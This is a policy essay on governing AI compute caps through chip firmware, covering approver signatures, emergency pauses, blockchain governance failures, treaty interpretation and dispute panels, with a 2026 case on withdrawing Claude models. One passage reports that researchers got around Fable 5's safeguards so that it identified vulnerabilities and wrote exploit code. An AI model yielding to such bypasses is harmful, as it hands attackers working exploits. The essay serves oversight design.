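Such a ratchet could make sense after a serious accident, when governments agreed that AI was dangerous but did not know how dangerous. The first chips might block all large computations, and the approvers could then permit more types of work as they learned which were safe. But the approvers could never tighten the cap when algorithms improved. They also could not force owners to fix a flaw in the original firmware, even one that allowed forbidden runs.

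The opposite ratchet, which would allow the cap only to fall, would protect it from any pressure to raise it. But it would also make any mistaken or malicious cut permanent. If the approvers lowered the cap because of a false alarm, the vaccine laboratory could never get its computing power back without new chips. Attackers who controlled the keys for just a day could set the cap close to zero.

### Different thresholds for tightening and loosening

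A milder form of the same idea is to require more signatures to loosen a cap than to tighten it. Suppose any three of five approvers can lower the cap, but raising it takes four. With the earlier figures, a necessary tightening would fail 0.9% of the time, and attackers would have a 0.003% chance of controlling enough keys to loosen the cap.

Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, use a similar asymmetry in a model for governing AI agents, systems that act on their own. People spend a special currency to support or oppose an agent, and the outcome determines whether it receives a signed licence for computing power. An agent needs a larger margin of support to start or restart than to continue, which prevents it from switching on and off with every small change in opinion. A separate safety ceiling covers catastrophic or irreversible harm and applies however much support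 an agent has. Chandra and colleagues therefore assume that somebody else has already set this ceiling.

Because lowering the cap takes three approvers and raising it takes four, a temporary majority could do lasting harm. Three approvers could lower the cap far enough to cripple a competitor's research, and the change would stand until four agreed to undo it. Limiting how far three approvers can lower the cap in one year would reduce this danger, but it would also slow their response if they discovered that smaller runs are dangerous.

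The chip also has to distinguish changes that tighten the limit from changes that loosen it. An update might lower the cap from 10²⁵ to 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP but stop counting the operations used in reinforcement learning, so developers could train more capable models than before. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a smaller majority could approve changes to a parameter file within a set range, while changes to the whole system would need a larger one. Applied here, three signatures would be enough to lower the cap, but any change to how chips count operations would need at least four. Some changes that tighten the rules would then also need at least four, but that is better than letting a change that loosens them pass with three.

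### Replacing the signature scheme

All these rules work only if nobody can forge a signature. An attacker who breaks the mathematics behind the signatures can forge all five at once, however many the chips require. Powerful quantum computers, if anyone builds them, could break the most common signature schemes. Petrie and Aarne therefore recommend quantum-resistant signatures, but experts have had less time to look for weaknesses in these newer schemes.

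On 14 May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation, the US standards agency NIST selected HAWK as one of nine candidates for the third round of its search for new signature standards (*Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026). On 28 July, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK that its Claude Mythos Preview model had developed in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The researcher who supervised the model was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reports that the attack reduced the expected work needed to break a small version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

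HAWK's designers withdrew it about 17 hours after the attack became public, according to Qtonic Quantum Research Team (2026), and NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* now lists it as withdrawn. HAWK's larger keys are still impractical to break, and no real system depended on the scheme. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that people could still use HAWK securely, but no longer efficiently enough for it to compete. A human researcher reached similar results later the same week. A chip designer who had chosen HAWK in May because experts had reviewed it for years would have needed a replacement by August.

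Some chip designs would make it impossible to replace a cryptographic method on the chip if it became unsafe. Ansari warns that when such a method is built into hardware, the owner has to replace the hardware itself. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) presents a design with thousands of small security blocks on each chip. The design stores its public keys in memory that nobody can rewrite, and checks signatures with a fixed circuit for a common scheme that quantum computers could break. The paper suggests that the design could require approval from several independent bodies, but their independence would not help if somebody broke the scheme they all used.

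The chips will use the old signature scheme to check the update that installs its replacement, so the update has to arrive before attackers can forge the old signatures. Once they can, they can send the chips an update of their own. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, less than two months before publishing it. If chips with 90-day licences had used HAWK, some could still have been relying on it when the attack became public. The larger keys would have given the approvers more time in HAWK's case, but SIKE, a candidate in an earlier NIST competition, failed so completely that a laptop could break it in an hour.

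The chips could guard against this by requiring two signatures from each approver, made with schemes that rely on different mathematics. NIST's nine candidates came from five mathematical families, so a designer has some choice. An attacker would have to break both schemes to forge an update, and if one failed, the other would still protect the update that replaced the broken scheme. Checking both signatures requires a larger and more complicated program, which has to be free of mistakes.

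Whoever can replace the signature scheme can also replace the approvers, because a new scheme comes with new keys. That is a reason to require more signatures for this change than for a new cap. But requiring all five would let a single approver block the change and leave every chip dependent on a scheme that everyone knew was failing. Requiring four of the five signatures is probably better, even for states that insist on a veto over the cap.

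## Emergency changes without a backdoor

Collecting signatures for a new ruleset takes days at best, and getting it onto every chip may take months. A firmware flaw or a broken signature scheme may need to be fixed sooner. Smart-contract developers have had trouble both with procedures that were too slow for an emergency and with ones that were too fast.

### Compound and Beanstalk

Compound is a lending service on Ethereum whose users vote on changes to its code with a token called COMP. At the end of September 2021, an update they had approved took effect with a small mistake, apparently a wrong comparison sign, and the contract began paying some users far more COMP than they had earned. About 280,000 COMP, worth around $80 million, was at risk. People noticed within hours, but any fix had to go through a two-day review, three days of voting and a two-day timelock, a required wait before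 an approved change takes effect.

A small group could pause borrowing and several other functions in an emergency, but not the payment of COMP. On 3 October, with the fix still days away, somebody triggered a public function that moved roughly 200,000 more COMP, worth about $68 million, into the faulty contract. Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, could only ask recipients to keep 10% as a reward and return the rest, which some did. The fix took effect more than a week after the faulty update.

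Beanstalk, a service that issued a digital currency meant to stay worth one dollar, had a faster procedure. Once a proposal was 24 hours old, an emergency clause let two-thirds of the votes put it into effect immediately. On 16 April 2022 an attacker submitted a proposal to send themselves Beanstalk's reserves. A day later they borrowed about $1 billion in flash loans, which need no collateral because the borrower has to repay them within the same transaction. Depositing the money in Beanstalk gave the attacker more than two-thirds of the votes. They passed the proposal, took the reserves and repaid the loans, all in that one transaction. The attacker kept about $77 million. Beanstalk's total loss was about $182 million, partly because its own currency collapsed.

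No single waiting period would have suited both services. Compound needed to act within hours, while Beanstalk's users needed more than a day to notice what they were about to lose. Beanstalk also counted votes that somebody had held for only a few seconds, a mistake unrelated to speed. Compound counted only votes already held when voting opened, so a flash loan would have been useless there.

Beanstalk's emergency clause was also far broader than it needed to be. It allowed any change, including giving away the reserves. Compound's users would have been safe if somebody had been able to stop the payments for a week.

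### Stopping, patching and loosening

The same distinction applies to chips. An emergency power could pause work, fix code that enforces the rule incorrectly, or loosen the rule itself. A mistake would do much more harm in some of these cases than in others.

Suppose a firmware flaw lets a developer hide operations from the 10²⁵ FLOP cap. With as many chips as the vaccine laboratory, a dishonest developer could hide 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations in a week, more than the whole cap. Stopping training within a day would limit the hidden operations to about a sixth of the cap. If the alarm were false, an honest laboratory would lose some time and money but could resume from a saved copy of its model. There should therefore be a fast way to order a stop, but only for large training runs, because a power to stop every chip would also switch off the models that hospitals rely on.

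A patch needs more care, because a hurried one can create a new vulnerability, as Pike Finance's did. But once the dangerous work has stopped, the engineers can take several days to test the patch. The chips could also require a proof that the new code accepts only runs that the old code would have accepted. A fix for hidden operations would meet this condition, because it makes the chips count more operations. A fix for counting some operations twice would fail it, and the chips could not easily distinguish such a fix from a higher cap. That fix should therefore go through the ordinary procedure, even though legitimate work would suffer in the meantime.

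There should be no fast way to loosen the limits, because a model trained during a mistaken exception can be copied and nobody can reliably recover every copy. The hardest case for this view is an epidemic in which the vaccine laboratory needs a run of more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A run of that size would take at least 58 days on the laboratory's chips. If an exemption took two weeks, the laboratory could start immediately, reach the cap on the sixth day and then wait about eight days. People could still die because of that delay. States could shorten it by reviewing the project before any epidemic, so that the approvers would only have to sign a permission for that run.

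If an emergency requires a lower cap, the approvers could stop runs above the lower figure for a few weeks while they negotiate a permanent change. But they should reject any fast exception for keeping up with a reckless rival, like the escape clause in Anthropic's first policy, because every competitor in a race can claim that emergency.

### Security councils

Many blockchain networks have a security council, a group of named people who hold the keys for making urgent changes. Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions more cheaply than Ethereum and records the results there, has a council of 12. Under the rules it adopted in 2023, token holders elect six members every six months, and no more than three members may come from one organisation. Ordinary changes to the network's core code take about five weeks, but nine council members can change the code immediately.

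Arbitrum's constitution reserves this power for real security emergencies, such as a critical vulnerability, and requires a public report afterwards. Token holders can vote to reduce the power or abolish it. But the code checks only that nine members have signed, and cannot determine whether there is an emergency.

The council took a broad view of its power in April 2026, after thieves robbed another service, Kelp DAO, and moved some of the proceeds to Arbitrum. It took more than 30,000 ether, worth about $70 million, from the thieves' address and put it where only a further decision by Arbitrum's governance could release it. Although Arbitrum's own code had no flaw, the council used a power meant for repairing the network to seize money from one account.

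Optimism, a similar network, used its emergency power more narrowly. In August 2024, audits found flaws in its new system, which let anyone challenge false withdrawals. Nobody had exploited the flaws. With authority from the network's security council, the Optimism Foundation switched back to an older system in which only approved parties could make challenges. The permanent repair went through an ordinary vote and took effect the following month.

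Some standards would stop a council from doing what Arbitrum's did. To earn the highest rating from L2BEAT, which rates these networks, a network must limit its council's immediate action to bugs that the blockchain itself can prove. Users must have at least 30 days to leave before any other unwanted change. Buterin proposed a similar rule in 2022, in which two separately written programs check the same transactions. The council has emergency power only if their results contradict each other, which proves that at least one is wrong, and it may then decide which to follow.

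Chips could use this rule if rival blocs each supplied a guarantee processor. If one processor counted 9 × 10²⁴ operations and the other counted 1.1 × 10²⁵, the approvers could accept either count but not substitute a third. The rule would miss a flaw that both processors shared, such as a mistake in the specification both teams used. It also cannot prove that a cap is too high, because no program can check that.

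The governance system launched in 2024 by ZKsync, another network built on Ethereum, set different thresholds for freezing the network and patching it. Three of the 12 council members could freeze the network for 12 hours, and nine could freeze it for seven days. An immediate patch needed approval from nine council members, five of eight separate guardians and the ZKsync foundation. The council could not keep renewing a freeze, because it had to wait for an upgrade before starting another.

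### The backdoor objection

Some critics would reject even the 12-hour freeze, because they consider any outside power over a device a backdoor. Their best-known example is the Clipper chip, which the US government proposed in 1993 for encrypting telephone calls. Each chip had its own secret key, and two government agencies would each hold half. Investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen to that chip's calls. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could forge the data that identified the key, so they could encrypt their calls without letting the government listen. The government eventually abandoned the plan.

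When officials again sought access to encrypted data two decades later, Blaze and 14 other specialists responded with *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). They warned that such access could introduce security flaws that are hard to detect, and asked how anyone would govern a worldwide system while respecting human rights and the rule of law. Intruders had already exploited built-in access in 2004 and 2005, when they used the wiretapping functions of a Greek mobile network to listen to about 100 people, including the prime minister.

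The dispute reached AI chips in the summer of 2025. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that China's internet regulator demanded documents about an alleged backdoor in the H20, a chip NVIDIA made for Chinese data centres. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reports that the company's chief security officer, David Reber, denied the allegation again that August. In NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber also responded to proposals by US policymakers. He pointed out that the company's chips run medical scanners and air-traffic systems, and opposed controls that could disable them "without user knowledge and consent". NVIDIA also had a commercial reason to object, since Chinese customers were unlikely to buy a chip that Washington could turn off.

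Supporters of FlexHEG reply that their proposal is almost the opposite of the Clipper chip, whose encryption method was secret. Petrie and colleagues want a fully open design that anyone can audit. Under a common ruleset, whoever sets the rules cannot easily single out one owner. Petrie and colleagues treat powers over particular devices separately, and would like authorities to be able to prove which licences they have issued or withheld. Chips that must contact a server to confirm their location could do so anonymously, so that the server could not refuse to answer one owner's chips.

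Aarne and Petrie add ways for rivals to build the device without trusting each other. Each bloc could make the protective enclosures for the other's chips, since each would want the other's enclosures to be impossible for the other to open. The blocs would not make each other's guarantee processors, because a hidden flaw in the licensing function could let the maker restrict the other's chips. Aarne and Petrie also concede that reviewers may miss a subtle weakness in a published design. Many cryptographers suspect that the US National Security Agency put one into Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that the government published as a standard. Aarne and Petrie therefore want designers from rival states to justify every choice to each other.

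This answers the objection about secrecy better than the one about added complexity. Any emergency function gives attackers another target, however many governments have approved it. What they could gain depends on the function. An attacker who captures a power to stop training runs can do expensive damage to a country's AI industry, but one who captures a power to loosen the cap can train the system the cap was meant to prevent.

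### A test for emergency powers

A reviewer can ask five questions about an emergency power: whether its holder can act alone, act in secret, target selected devices, loosen the rule, and make changes that have no expiry date. The following table applies these questions to four of the powers described above, replacing devices with accounts or users where necessary.

| Power | Alone? | In secret? | On selected targets? | To loosen protection? | Without expiry? |
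|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper key recovery | Yes: two agencies, one government | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Beanstalk's emergency clause | Yes, with borrowed votes | No: a day's public notice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Arbitrum's council | No: nine of 12 | Until it reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ZKsync's short freeze | No: three of 12 | No | No | No | No: 12 hours |

The answers are not equally important. Whatever the other answers are, nobody should be able to loosen the rule alone or in secret. But targeting particular devices can be legitimate. Aarne and Petrie suggest denying licences to chips that a government has reported as lost, which would reassure other states that the chips are not running in a hidden data centre. If the approvers publish the list of chips, an owner whose chips are listed by mistake can complain.

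Several signers should still count as acting "alone" if their interests are not independent. The Clipper chip program split each key between two agencies, but both answered to the same president. The power should count as used "in secret" only if its use is hidden, because the technical details of a flaw may have to stay secret until the chips are patched. The approvers could publish a fingerprint of their confidential report on the first day and the report itself later, so that anyone could check that they had not changed their reasons afterwards.

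### The order to withdraw two Claude models

The US government used an emergency power over AI in June 2026, by sending a letter rather than a command to a chip. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of security partners. Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their method got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive raised the problem with the White House on 11 June. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that officials spent about a day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

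On the evening of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the practical effect "a global kill switch".

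The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company without public consultation. Senior White House officials had discussed the matter, but the department did not need the agreement of a court, Congress or an independent technical body.

It could also act largely in secret, because such letters are confidential. The public learned of the order from Anthropic and could read it only when Bloomberg published it four days later, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models. But Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received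 no specific details of the concern.

The order applied to two models from one company. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including two from OpenAI, and found that all could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the vulnerability. The government took the bypass much more seriously than Anthropic did. David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, said that it made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that some observers suspected a political motive because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic in February. Outsiders had little way to judge this suspicion because the government had published no standard that they could apply to other companies' models.

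The order did not loosen any safety rule, which is the strongest point in its favour. Withdrawing a model by mistake inconveniences its users but does not create a new danger. However, Rozenshtein points out that restricting foreign employees might have kept out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

The order had no expiry date and applied "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted organisations from the restrictions on Mythos. Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports that he cited "significant progress" in talks and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases. It also reports that he reserved the right to change the terms again. The department lifted the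 controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day.

By then the company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported method in more than 99% of cases but also rejected more harmless requests. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models, dedicated staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic had already been cooperating with the government for almost two years, so it might have offered much of this anyway. But a company is in a poor position to refuse requests for such commitments while its best product is unavailable indefinitely, and a stop that expires gives whoever controls it less bargaining power.

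The order therefore fails four parts of the test and passes the one about loosening. The government may still have been right to act quickly, since officials had a warning from a credible company and writing a public regulation could have taken months. But they could have acted just as fast with an order that lapsed after seven days unless an independent body examined the evidence and confirmed it. An Anthropic customer sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers, but lawsuits are a poor substitute for an expiry date because courts seldom decide such cases within weeks.

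US export law already has a temporary category for newly controlled technology. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) suggests that the Commerce Department could use it to publish common technical thresholds for all developers. An item normally leaves the category after a year unless the department renews the classification or adopts a permanent one. A year is far too long for an emergency stop, but the time limit at least forces the department to decide again.

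Instead, the emergency power became part of ordinary practice. On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, and it reportedly received approval for a general release on 8 July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the order against Anthropic made such requests hard to refuse. It accepts that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily, but calls for compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. The administration reportedly completed a framework for future releases in August but had not published it by mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered and who was allowed to see it.

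### A flaw found on day 1

In the example of the five approvers and the 10²⁵ FLOP cap, a researcher tells the approvers on day 1 that chips sometimes lose part of their log when they restart, so a developer could hide operations by restarting the chips at the right moments. Because owners can block a command to stop, the approvers have to wait for licences to run out, and 90 days is far too long to wait.

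One solution is to require a daily permit for any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the cap. Smaller jobs and finished models would not need one. Each permit would need signatures from four of the five approvers, whose computers would normally sign automatically. Any two approvers could then pause all large runs within a day by withholding their signatures.

Daily permits could also stop the chips by accident. If each approver's computer failed on 1% of days, independently of the others, two or more would fail on the same day about once in three years. Aarne and Petrie describe an arrangement that better protects against abuse, in which a device stops only if every one of several major states refuses to license it. But in this emergency, a single state that wanted to exploit the flaw could keep its own chips running by licensing them.

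The two approvers who start the pause should not be able to continue it indefinitely. After seven days without a full permit, the chips could accept one with three signatures, and after 30 days one with two. A pause would then need the support of three approvers to last beyond day 7 and four beyond day 30. An owner could try to reach the lower requirement sooner by leaving chips without permits for a week before a pause, but would have to guess when one was coming.

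| Day | Who may act | What they may do | What lapses unless confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any two approvers | Pause training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP | The pause, on day 7, unless a third approver supports it |
| 7 | Any four approvers | Install a patch that cannot make the chips count fewer operations | The patch's approval, on day 30 |
| 30 | Any four approvers, after a public draft and a timelock | Confirm or replace the patch | A continuing pause, unless four approvers support it |

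The approvers would publish the draft permanent fix soon after day 7, so that the timelock could end by day 30. Nobody could raise the cap through the emergency procedure. A proposal to raise it would have to go through the ordinary procedure from the beginning, even if it was submitted on day 1.

If the approvers did not confirm the patch by day 30, the chips should not go back to the flawed code. They could keep the patch but accept no run above 10²⁴ FLOP until four approvers agreed on a permanent fix. An emergency patch should not become permanent through inaction, because even a patch that only makes chips count more can be abusive. For example, it might count every operation ten times on a type of chip that only one country uses. The lower ceiling would affect every state, so they would all have a reason to agree on a permanent fix. A real drawback is that any two approvers could keep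 the ceiling low by refusing to confirm a good patch.

Two allied approvers might also start a new pause every few weeks to damage a competitor. To prevent this, the chips could require three refusals for any further pause during the next 90 days. If two approvers then discovered a second flaw, they would have to persuade a third before stopping anything.

The vaccine laboratory would save its partly trained model on day 1 and resume after the patch, perhaps on day 8. The patch would not recover the missing parts of old logs, so inspectors would still have to find out whether anyone had exploited the flaw before day 1. If a developer had already trained a forbidden model that way, no update to the chips would remove it.

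## Settling disputes about what the rule means

Everyone agreed that the restart flaw made the chips miscount, but more often the owner of a stopped chip and the states that want it stopped will disagree about whether anything has gone wrong. Suppose the vaccine laboratory has trained a general protein model with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It then uses 10,000 of its 20,000 chips for a second run of the same size, to train that model further to design antibodies. The model's log already includes the first run's 6 × 10²⁴ operations, so the chips stop on the fifth day, when the total reaches the cap of 10²⁵, and the laboratory appeals.

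The laboratory could make any of three complaints. It might argue that the chips measured wrongly, for example by counting some work twice after engineers replaced a failed chip. It might accept the count but argue that the work was two projects, each below the cap, so the rule doesn't cover them together. Or it might accept that the rule covers them but argue that a cap on protein models is pointless. Engineers can usually settle a dispute about measurement from the records, but they have no special authority over what the states meant by a "run", and even less over whether the cap is a good idea. A laboratory that only dislikes the cap has an incentive to present its objection as a question of meaning.

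### Why code does not end the argument

Grimmelmann (2019), in *All smart contracts are ambiguous*, argues that code only hides a contract's ambiguity, though supporters of smart contracts hoped it would leave nothing to interpret. He starts from an American lawsuit over a contract for "chicken". The buyer expected young birds suitable for frying, while the seller thought any chicken would do. The court looked at dictionaries, trade customs and market prices, found evidence for both sides, and ruled against the buyer because the buyer had the burden of proving the narrower meaning.

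This can happen even in a programming language. The expression 3/2 gives 1 in Python 2.7 and 1.5 in Python 3.7, because the people who maintain Python changed what the division sign means. Grimmelmann argues that no program can determine the meaning of its own language, so the language's meaning always depends on an agreement among the people who use it.

A chip limit depends on such agreements too. If a firmware update changes how chips count low-precision operations, the same line in the ruleset, "stop at 10²⁵", will stop different runs. A ruling on the cap should therefore name the firmware version as well as the ruleset. Grimmelmann's argument still leaves code less vague than ordinary language, because two chips with the same firmware and the same log will produce the same result. The laboratory objects that the states did not intend that result.

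Werbach and Cornell (2017) argue in *Contracts Ex Machina* that contract law exists mainly to deal with grievances after something has gone wrong. Self-executing code makes a breach impossible and offers no remedy afterwards, but people will still have grievances and will find another way to pursue them. The DAO's terms of service gave its code precedence over any explanation in ordinary language, but Ethereum's users still reversed the theft.

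Sklaroff argues in *Smart Contracts and the Cost of Inflexibility* that parties to a smart contract lose the ability to use deliberately loose terms, such as a duty to act reasonably, and the freedom not to enforce the contract. For example, a supplier that sends poor goods may offer the customer an extra 60 days to pay. Under an ordinary contract, the two can simply agree to this. Under a smart contract, they have to write a new contract unless the original already allowed for the extension. Even companies that promote the technology use ordinary contracts when the future is uncertain. In 2017 the blockchain companies Ripple and R3 sued each other over an option that had come to be worth about $1 billion. The deal that included the option also obliged R3 to negotiate in good faith, a duty that Sklaroff thinks nobody could have turned into code.

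For a red line, losing the ability to forgive a violation is partly intentional, because states would choose automatic enforcement to prevent anyone from doing so. They would still need someone to decide whether a violation had occurred.

### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and weapons nobody had built

In a 1972 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against ballistic missiles to two sites each, later reduced to one. In Article V they promised not to develop, test or deploy systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land vehicles. The negotiators knew that lasers or other devices might replace interceptor missiles and radars, so they added Agreed Statement D. Under it, if systems "based on other physical principles" were created in the future, specific limits on them would be "subject to discussion" and agreement (Federation of American Scientists,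 *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements Regarding the Treaty*, 1972). The treaty also set up the Standing Consultative Commission as a forum for these discussions.

The clause mattered little until one side wanted to build such a system. In 1983 President Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme that included space-based defences. On 6 October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty allowed both sides to develop and test systems based on new physical concepts and banned only their deployment.

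Until then, US officials had held that Article V banned the development and testing of every space-based system, whatever technology it used. On this restrictive reading, Agreed Statement D only added that the parties could not deploy new kinds of fixed, land-based systems without a further agreement. Government lawyers now proposed a permissive reading. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact* (1986), they relied on the treaty's definition of a missile defence system, which described the technology of 1972. If newer devices fell outside that definition, Article V did not apply to them. Agreed Statement D still applied, but it mentioned only an obligation not to deploy them.

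The day after the broadcast, Nitze told McFarlane in *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State* that the legal question was ambiguous. The negotiating record showed that the United States had wanted strict controls on futuristic systems and the Soviet Union had resisted them. The United States was now arguing that it had failed to get those controls.

Nitze also warned that the permissive reading could weaken an American accusation against the Soviet Union. The United States was accusing the Soviets of breaking the treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Soviets said the radar tracked objects in space, a purpose that another agreed statement exempted without qualification. To call the radar a violation, the Americans had to read that exemption in light of the whole treaty. They could hardly insist on this while reading Agreed Statement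 D by itself.

According to McFarlane's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* (1985), the new reading emerged while officials were looking for the limits on their own programme. This doesn't prove that the reading was wrong, but people who want a text to permit something are likely to read it that way. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* argued that the two readings were equally correct in law, so the choice between them was a matter of policy. That conclusion is convenient for a government that interprets its own obligations, because it can then choose the reading it prefers.

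The Soviet Union said that acting on the new, permissive reading would violate the treaty. Gerard Smith, the chief US negotiator in 1972, complained that it would gut the agreement, and many NATO allies opposed it. On 11 October Reagan signed a compromise, set out in the White House's *The ABM Treaty and the SDI Program* (1985). He called the permissive reading "fully justified" but kept the programme within the restrictive one, accepting that this would make the research slower and more expensive.

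Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger kept pressing for the permissive reading. In 1987 he complained that a test designed to intercept its target had been "redesigned to miss", according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*. That year Senator Sam Nunn reviewed the record and rejected the permissive reading, and Congress limited funding to tests allowed under the restrictive one. The Clinton administration formally returned to the restrictive reading in 1993.

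Even under the permissive reading, Agreed Statement D barred each side from deploying a new kind of system without the other's agreement. But the negotiators did not write plainly what either side could do before they reached agreement, and they set no deadline for the discussion. A similar clause for AI should specify what developers may do with a new training method while the states are still arguing about it. For example, it could permit small trials but no run above 10²³ FLOP.

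### A forum that could discuss but not decide

The Standing Consultative Commission consisted of delegations from the two governments, and the American delegation worked from instructions that the president had approved, as the CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (2005) explains. The commission had no judges, so it could settle a dispute only if both governments wanted to.

The two sides often agreed when the question was technical. The Standing Consultative Commission's *Common Understanding* (1985), which they signed four months before McFarlane's broadcast, dealt with the use of air-defence radars at missile test ranges. They made no progress on Krasnoyarsk. By August 1988 the United States had been demanding a correction for more than five years, in the commission and elsewhere, according to a US statement reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (1988). Richard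 Perle, an assistant defence secretary who saw the problem as violations, had dismissed the commission as "a technical forum to deal with ambiguities" in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*.

He was right about the radar. In an internal note of December 1986, published by George Washington University, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev conceded that it contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inland. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reports that the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, acknowledged the violation to the Soviet parliament in October 1989, almost three years after Katayev's note. An independent body with access to the site might have established the facts much sooner, but it could not have forced the Soviets to dismantle the radar.

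Duffy and Loukiantzev judge that the commission resolved disputes productively except when political relations were most hostile. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, and Compliance Resolution in US–Russian Arms Control*, likewise find that success often depended on politics rather than technical points. This makes the commission a seriously flawed model for AI, because states are most likely to dispute a training run when they already distrust each other.

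### Letting token holders vote

Blockchain developers have tried the opposite arrangement, in which outsiders always reach a decision. A smart contract cannot detect whether a seller has delivered a car, so it relies on an oracle, a person or service that reports facts to it. Grimmelmann points out that an oracle also settles what a contract's words mean, because if it reports that the seller delivered "chicken", the contract treats the birds as chicken.

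UMA is an oracle that works by voting. Someone proposes an answer and puts down a deposit. If nobody challenges the answer within a set time, often two hours, it stands. If someone challenges it and the dispute goes to a vote, holders of UMA's token decide, with votes in proportion to the tokens they have committed. Voters in the minority lose a small part of their tokens. This penalty is supposed to encourage honest answers, because voters will expect others to choose the truth, but it also gives them a reason to guess what the largest holders will say.

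Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, uses UMA to settle disputed bets. In March 2025 users had traded about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with President Trump before April. Ukraine and the United States had made no deal by the deadline and signed one only on 30 April, but the UMA vote came out as "yes". One holder had reportedly cast about 5 million tokens through three accounts, a quarter of all the votes. Polymarket admitted that the result contradicted its clarification of the question, but refused refunds because it did not consider this a market failure.

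A larger dispute that summer was purely about meaning. People had traded more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's President Zelensky would wear a suit before July. In late June he was photographed at a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers. Several news organisations called the outfit a suit, but UMA's voters decided that he had not worn one.

Token holders can bet on the same questions they judge, and nobody requires them to give reasons. Sklaroff made a related objection to earlier blockchain courts, whose judges changed and were unaccountable, leaving parties with no precedents to cite and no way to know which arguments would work. For an AI limit, the judges must have no stake in the result, and it must be impossible for one participant to acquire a quarter of the votes. The judges should also have to give reasons for their decisions.

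### How much power should judges have?

Independent judges may still be wrong. In *The Role of Dispute Settlement Procedures in International Trade Agreements* (2011), the economists Giovanni Maggi and Robert Staiger study governments that choose the text of an agreement and the powers of its dispute body together. The body might interpret vague terms, fill gaps, or overrule a clear obligation that turns out to be harmful, but it has imperfect information about which outcome would be best for the governments jointly. The governments can write a looser agreement and leave more to the body if its information is good, but they do better with a rigid text and a body that only enforces it if its information is poor.

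The panel of judges should interpret unclear terms and fill gaps, but leave a clear cap to the approvers. Suppose, for illustration, that a clear cap gives the wrong answer for one run in ten and the panel is wrong one time in five. Letting the panel overrule the cap in every case would double the mistakes. But if the text is so unclear that the chips' answer is right only half the time, the same panel would cut mistakes from 50% to 20%.

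The World Trade Organization forbids its judges to add to or diminish members' rights and obligations. The United States complained that the organisation's Appellate Body did so, treated its own rulings as precedents and missed its 90-day deadline. The US government blocked the appointment of new judges, and from December 2019 the body had too few members to hear appeals. A government that lost a case could then leave the dispute unresolved by appealing. States that set up a panel for AI disputes should appoint its members before any dispute arises and let them serve until their replacements are appointed.

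### Blocking or allowing the run during the appeal

If the panel takes 30 days to decide the case and the laboratory's 10,000 chips stay idle at an assumed $2 an hour each, the delay costs $14.4 million. The laboratory needs another 2 × 10²⁴ operations to finish the run, which would take its chips 2.3 days. If the run continued during the appeal, the laboratory would have its model, and perhaps copies of it, long before the ruling, which would in effect decide the case in the laboratory's favor.

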